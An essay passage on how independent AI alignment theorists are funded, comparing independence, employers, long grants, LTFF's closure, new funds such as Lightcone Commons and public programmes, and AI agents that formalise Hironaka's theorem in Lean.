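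### The case for independence

Wentworth's case for independence starts from the field's lack of a paradigm. An organisation that hires researchers usually has an agenda, and without a paradigm that agenda is a guess about which questions matter. If the guess is wrong, hiring more people to pursue the agenda will not help. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth was fairly sure that the existing approaches were not enough. He thought the field needed people who were not committed to its senior researchers' strategies and could identify the main problems themselves.

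He told newcomers to draw on whatever they knew that other alignment researchers did not. In his work on agency, he used ideas from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Someone who knew programming, a little machine learning and the same blogs as everyone else would probably come up with ideas others had already tried. He therefore wanted to recruit somewhat older people with a broad technical education. The field had mostly attracted undergraduates, partly because they were willing to work for very little.

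By the end of 2024 Wentworth was unhappy with what the field had become. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*, published that December, he blamed the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. He argued that newcomers see no way to start on the central problem, so they turn to an easier one nearby. Because they have results to show, they get funding and attract students, who learn to see the easier problem as the field's real work. Wentworth suggested recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because he thought they were less likely to give up on the hard part.

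Independent researchers also face pressure to choose easy problems. A short grant leaves little time before the next application, and an easy problem is much more likely to have produced something by then. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that both jobs and funding in AI safety discourage ambitious research. He considered listing people who had taken risks on directions that failed, to celebrate them, but felt uncomfortable deciding whom to leave out.

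Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he needed to know which directions Braun meant. He was glad that ARC had attempted its ambitious work, given what people knew when it began. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field because the people doing it could have worked on something better. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. A funder who wants to reward ambition still has to decide which ambitious research to support.

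Wentworth's argument shows that theorists need freedom to choose their problems, and some employers also provide that freedom. MIRI paid Garrabrant to develop factored sets, a subject few other employers would have asked him to study. His freedom depended on MIRI's leaders continuing to believe in the work, much as a grantee's depends on the grantmakers' continued belief.

### The case for an employer

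In 2023 the founder of a new AI safety organisation argued that the field needed many more organisations, and that independent research was at best a temporary solution for a small group. He thought almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk of independent research. In his experience women were also less willing to take it than men, although he had no data on this. He also argued that most people preferred a regular job with colleagues and got more done in one.

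The point about risk complicates Wentworth's aim of recruiting older, more experienced people, who are the most likely to have a mortgage or children. People with savings can also last much longer on annual grants, so a field that relies on such grants selects partly for wealth.

The founder guessed that there were between two and twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher for those who might need half a year and a good mentor. He admitted he had no solid method and was biased because he had just started an organisation himself. His evidence came mainly from his own hiring round and from people whom laboratories and training programmes had turned away. Most of these people probably wanted to do experiments or engineering, so his evidence is of little use for estimating how many good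 theorists lack a job.

He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, including salary, office space and computing. A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million. He gave Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, which led to Timaeus, as an example of research promising enough to deserve more than $500,000 for a year.

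He also thought such bets would do the field little harm even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since their staff could move to others that were doing well. Theorists have fewer organisations to move to. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team, no similar organisation was ready to hire the whole team, and Demski needed about a year to replace his salary.

Critics of this plan said the field's real shortage was of good research agendas and people able to mentor newcomers. The founder replied that researchers learn to lead by trying, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. That seems a sensible way to learn experimental research, but it is harder to see what a group would repeat in agent foundations, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to prove.

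Supervision is the other main argument for an employer. A grantmaker may read a theorist's work closely only when the grant is up for renewal, and Habryka twice recommended money for Kosoy without being able to follow her agenda. A colleague in the same office can spot a mistake within days. Eth saw the lack of such criticism as one of the risks of working alone for years. But an employer who watches closely can be wrong about the value of a theory, and nobody knows yet whether MIRI's leaders were right to give up on theirs.

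Universities have traditionally offered professors security and freedom in return for lower pay than in industry. A commenter on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* asked why LTFF based its stipends on industry salaries when most of its individual grantees seemed to be doing academic work. Another commenter replied that prestige and tenure make up a good part of professors' compensation, and that LTFF could only offer money.

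### A test of long, forgiving grants

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studies what happens when a funder gives scientists some of that security. It compares two ways of funding American biomedical researchers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Scientists who lose the appointment get about two more years of reduced funding. NIH usually pays for a specified project and is less forgiving if the project fails.

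HHMI chooses outstanding scientists who would probably have done well on any grant, so Azoulay and his colleagues compared 73 of them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled the HHMI group's, and measured how much each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments began.

The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also moved into new topics more often. But they had more failures too, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, even after adjusting for each paper's age. One would expect this pattern if the security led them to try things that might not work.

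A simple calculation shows why the length of a grant could have this effect. Suppose a theorist can spend each year on a safe project, which always gives a modest result, or on a difficult one, which succeeds one time in five. If the funder renews the grant each year only when there is a result, a theorist who always chooses the difficult project has a 0.2⁴ chance, or about 1 in 600, of getting the four renewals needed for five years' work. With a single five-year grant, the theorist can make all five attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Annual renewal would therefore end funding for most theorists who choose hard problems, even if the funder never told anyone to avoid them.

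The study does not show which feature of HHMI's support mattered most. That support combined long terms, freedom, detailed criticism and prestige, and the comparison may not have fully accounted for differences in ability. The result supports long and forgiving funding, but it is not evidence for working alone, because the scientists kept their laboratories at their universities while HHMI paid their salaries.

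Independent alignment theorists have had very little funding of this sort. Kosoy's two-year stipend was unusually long. A small funder might find it easier to copy HHMI's way of ending support than its five-year terms. If MIRI had offered its theorists two years of reduced pay, for example, Demski could have kept working until mid-2026 without finding a new donor for his whole income.

### Why LTFF closed

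LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million altogether, according to EA Funds. The average grant was about $43,000. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, gives several reasons for the closure. Few funders made AI safety grants when LTFF began, but several now run large programmes for technical research, career changes and policy. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable.

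Parikh doubted that full-time grantmakers were well placed to spot good ideas others had overlooked, because they spend little time doing research or building organisations and so struggle to develop the deep knowledge needed to back something unfashionable. LTFF had instead relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of the week on that kind of work. Bergal had blamed this arrangement for some of the fund's delays in 2023, so applicants seem to have faced a choice between quick decisions and well-informed ones.

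The law also made LTFF's work difficult. A charity that pays another registered charity can largely rely on the recipient's legal status. If it pays an individual, it has to establish for itself that the work serves a charitable purpose, which is why Wentworth's open-ended research plan went to a private funder in 2021. Parikh wrote that many of the grants he found most exciting, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy, created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. He found himself considering only grants the centre could handle.

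He thought the centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work that way. The fund that succeeded LTFF can still make grants to individuals, and EA Funds is trying to make the process easier. But Parikh's account shows that an independent theorist can be expensive for a charity to pay, regardless of the size of the stipend or the quality of the research.

LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of roughly three-quarters, to fund people who had already applied and a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and gave the rest to the successor fund. One reader welcomed the platform's decision to waive its fees on LTFF's contribution, but saw a bigger conflict of interest in the fact that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

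### A fund for new organisations

The Transformative AI Fund's first $1 million was roughly what LTFF paid out in two months in 2023 and early 2024. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at another foundation. Most of its grants will be below $150,000. People can apply at any time, without an introduction. Lundin's team has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and how quickly it answers, but warned that replies would be slow at first.

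EA Funds is mainly backing new organisations. It expects a lot of money to reach AI safety soon, and thinks the field has too few organisations that can hire people and use the money. Fellowships and courses already help people enter the field, but would-be founders face months of uncertain fundraising. Whether a trial project goes ahead can depend on a first grant of $25,000.

The expected money comes mostly from people who own shares in AI companies. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to planned giving across all causes. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described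 the same prospect in September, when it still depended on two companies selling shares to the public, one of which, Anthropic, has since done so.

Much of this money may be hard to spend on individuals. In March 2026 *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were making AI safety grants, and that they would soon be directing more than $1 billion a year. Even with 60 grantmakers, each would have to place about $17 million a year. At LTFF's average grant size, that would be about 390 grants each, or more than one a day. Making a single large grant, such as Coefficient Giving's $36 million to Redwood Research, takes far less time.

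Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also invites founders to start ambitious projects on unsolved problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. A theorist might well have such a problem in mind, but would have to be willing to run the project too. Wentworth became an independent researcher partly to avoid that sort of administration.

The Transformative AI Fund may suit an unusual theorist better than its emphasis on organisations suggests, because EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for.

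### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is Habryka's attempt to let many donors share one set of applications and evaluators. It uses a version of the procedure he helped build for SFF. Evaluators rank projects by priority, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust and with how much money. If two donors want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to what each is giving away in that round. A donor giving $6 million and another giving $2 million would pay $75,000 and $25,000 of a $100,000 grant.

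Because nobody can veto a recommendation, a theorist may need only one evaluator who understands the work and one donor who trusts that evaluator. Evaluators can also recommend people who have not applied. Evaluators receive 2% of the money donors let them direct, and the platform takes another 3%.

Applicants to Lightcone Commons do not need to belong to an organisation and can be anywhere except in the few countries to which it is almost impossible to send money. *Apply for funding* says that Lightcone Commons will act as fiscal sponsor for individuals whose work counts as charitable. Some donors can also fund work that does not. The form has four required parts, which applicants can edit after submitting. This arrangement removes some of the paperwork that Demski and his donor spent about six months on.

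Lightcone Commons' first round was due to distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz, with further rounds about every three months. Even the lower figure is more than 40% of everything LTFF gave away in its nine years. Lightcone Commons has since decided the round's grants and published a report on them. SFF continues separately. Zvi, who had taken part in SFF's process four times and agreed to be one of Lightcone Commons' first evaluators, described the two as complementary in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

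Sharing applications saves researchers from writing a dozen separate ones, but it could spread a bad impression more quickly. Previously, a fund that relied on Moskovitz might independently consider someone whom Tallinn's advisers disliked. On the platform, both donors can read the same evaluations. They can still follow different evaluators, so the risk depends on how many evaluators know anything about alignment theory and how much they disagree.

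Some small grants are still available within the new system. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who mostly gives less than $50,000 at a time to individuals and very small organisations. The grantmaker prefers candidates who have already done visibly good work over those who write good applications, usually has at least a short call with them, and often helps them find contacts. Applicants have to go through Lightcone Commons or a similar site, where the grantmaker searches for phrases such as "superintelligence alignment".

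All these funders are exposed to the same danger, a crash at the leading AI companies. For a strategy meeting in October 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely those companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. If 10% is right and the risk stays constant, the chance of such a crash during five years of research is about 23%.

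Chen suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the companies' employees had much of their wealth tied to AI. Another commenter wondered whether this mattered, because money for AI safety might be worth much less if AI had stalled. That may be true of urgent work on the latest models. Theorists who expect their research to take decades could make good use of a slowdown, but it would also leave their donors poorer.

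### Where a theorist can apply

Fellowships offer colleagues and a mentor for a short time. MATS lasts about three months, and some fellows get an extension of six months or more. Wentworth and Kosoy have both mentored there. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, also runs a fellowship of about three months and still recruits people trained in other disciplines. Both programmes can help someone start working on alignment theory, but fellows need a job or a grant soon after finishing.

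Public money now pays for some theory too, mostly through universities and other institutions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, so at most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, far below LTFF's acceptance rate even in its leanest recorded period. The project's research agenda includes computational complexity, learning theory and game theory, all established academic fields. A theorist working in a less established area might find it harder to fit the agenda.

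The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, supports the Alignment Project and runs its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which has paid mathematicians to work on ways of proving that an AI system will behave safely. Government funders get their money from taxes, so the income they give theorists does not depend on the fortunes of a few technology investors, though ministers can still change their priorities.

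New organisations for theory have also appeared. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. They want to define safety precisely and then build systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers do with secure communication. This approach has something in common with agent foundations, but it has already worked in cryptography, which may make RESI easier to explain to a donor than a lone researcher's theory of abstraction.

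| Option | What it provides | Where the work happens | Main difficulty for a theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS or Principles of Intelligence | A stipend and a mentor for about three months | In a cohort of fellows | Needs other income soon afterwards |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually less than $150,000 | Anywhere | The fund started with only $1 million |
| Lightcone Commons | An amount that donors decide, and fiscal sponsorship if the work is charitable | Anywhere donors can send money | Needs an evaluator who understands the theory |
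| Alignment Project | At most about £450,000 on average, if the first 60 grantees share all the money | Mostly in universities and other institutions | Strong competition |
| A small theory organisation | A salary, colleagues and administration | With the team | Few posts, and the organisation has to raise money |
| Foresight Institute's hubs | Money, office space and computing, together or separately | San Francisco or Berlin | Prefers projects built around AI |

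None of these options gives a theorist working alone what HHMI gives its scientists. A small organisation comes closest, provided it has several years of funding and its leaders let researchers follow their own ideas.

### When AI can do the proofs

AI systems now prove major theorems that no human had proved, which raises the question of why anyone should pay human theorists. The most detailed example so far from alignment theory concerns the mathematics behind singular learning theory.

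That theory depends on a result called resolution of singularities, which Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. A singularity is a point where a shape is not smooth. The curve *y*² = *x*³, for instance, has a sharp point at the origin. Setting *x* = *t*² and *y* = *t*³ produces every point on the curve as *t* runs along a straight line, so a change of variables turns the pointed curve into a smooth one. Hironaka showed that something similar is possible for any shape that polynomial equations define. In a neural network, the parameter settings that give the best predictions form a shape full of singularities. Watanabe used Hironaka's theorem to simplify that shape and calculate the learning coefficient.

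*Import AI 478* (Clark, October 2026) described how a startup called Resolution used AI agents to write this theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A researcher first worked with the agents on a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. One agent then directed others, which worked through the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project stayed on course. They finished in about a week and produced some 600,000 lines. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory.

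The agents were formalising a theorem mathematicians had known for sixty years, and a person had chosen it because it would be useful for further research. Choosing the theorem may be the hardest part of the job to hand over. Wentworth and Lorell's main proof about natural latents takes a few lines once the two conditions are stated, but they spent far longer finding the conditions. Lean can confirm that a theorem about trustworthy successors follows from its definitions, but it cannot check whether the definition of "trustworthy" covers everything people care about.

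Proving theorems can also help with finding definitions, though. RESI points out that in cryptography the two develop together. A new construction can reveal the right concept, and a proof that something is impossible can show that the problem needs restating. A theorist who can test a definition in a week instead of a year can try many more. Demski, who had hoped for help of this kind, thought by 2026 that Claude had begun to provide it.

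AI may become better than people at choosing definitions too. If it does, a five-year grant to a human theorist could be poor value by its third year. But people would then have to decide whether to trust an AI's account of what makes an AI trustworthy, and would want someone who understood the subject well enough to check it.

Some funders have already begun to favor in-person work that uses AI. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, which offers grants alongside desks and computing in San Francisco and Berlin, gives priority to projects that use AI from the outset and to people who will work there in person. A theorist who prefers to work alone at home without AI would be a poor fit.

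The new methods could also remove one of the main advantages of independent theory, its low cost. The agents' work on Hironaka's theorem cost an estimated $135,000, almost as much as Demski's budget for a year. An average LTFF grant would have paid for a little over two days of it. These costs will probably fall, and many questions need far less computing, but for now a theorist who wants to work this way needs either a much larger grant or an employer who already pays for the machines.
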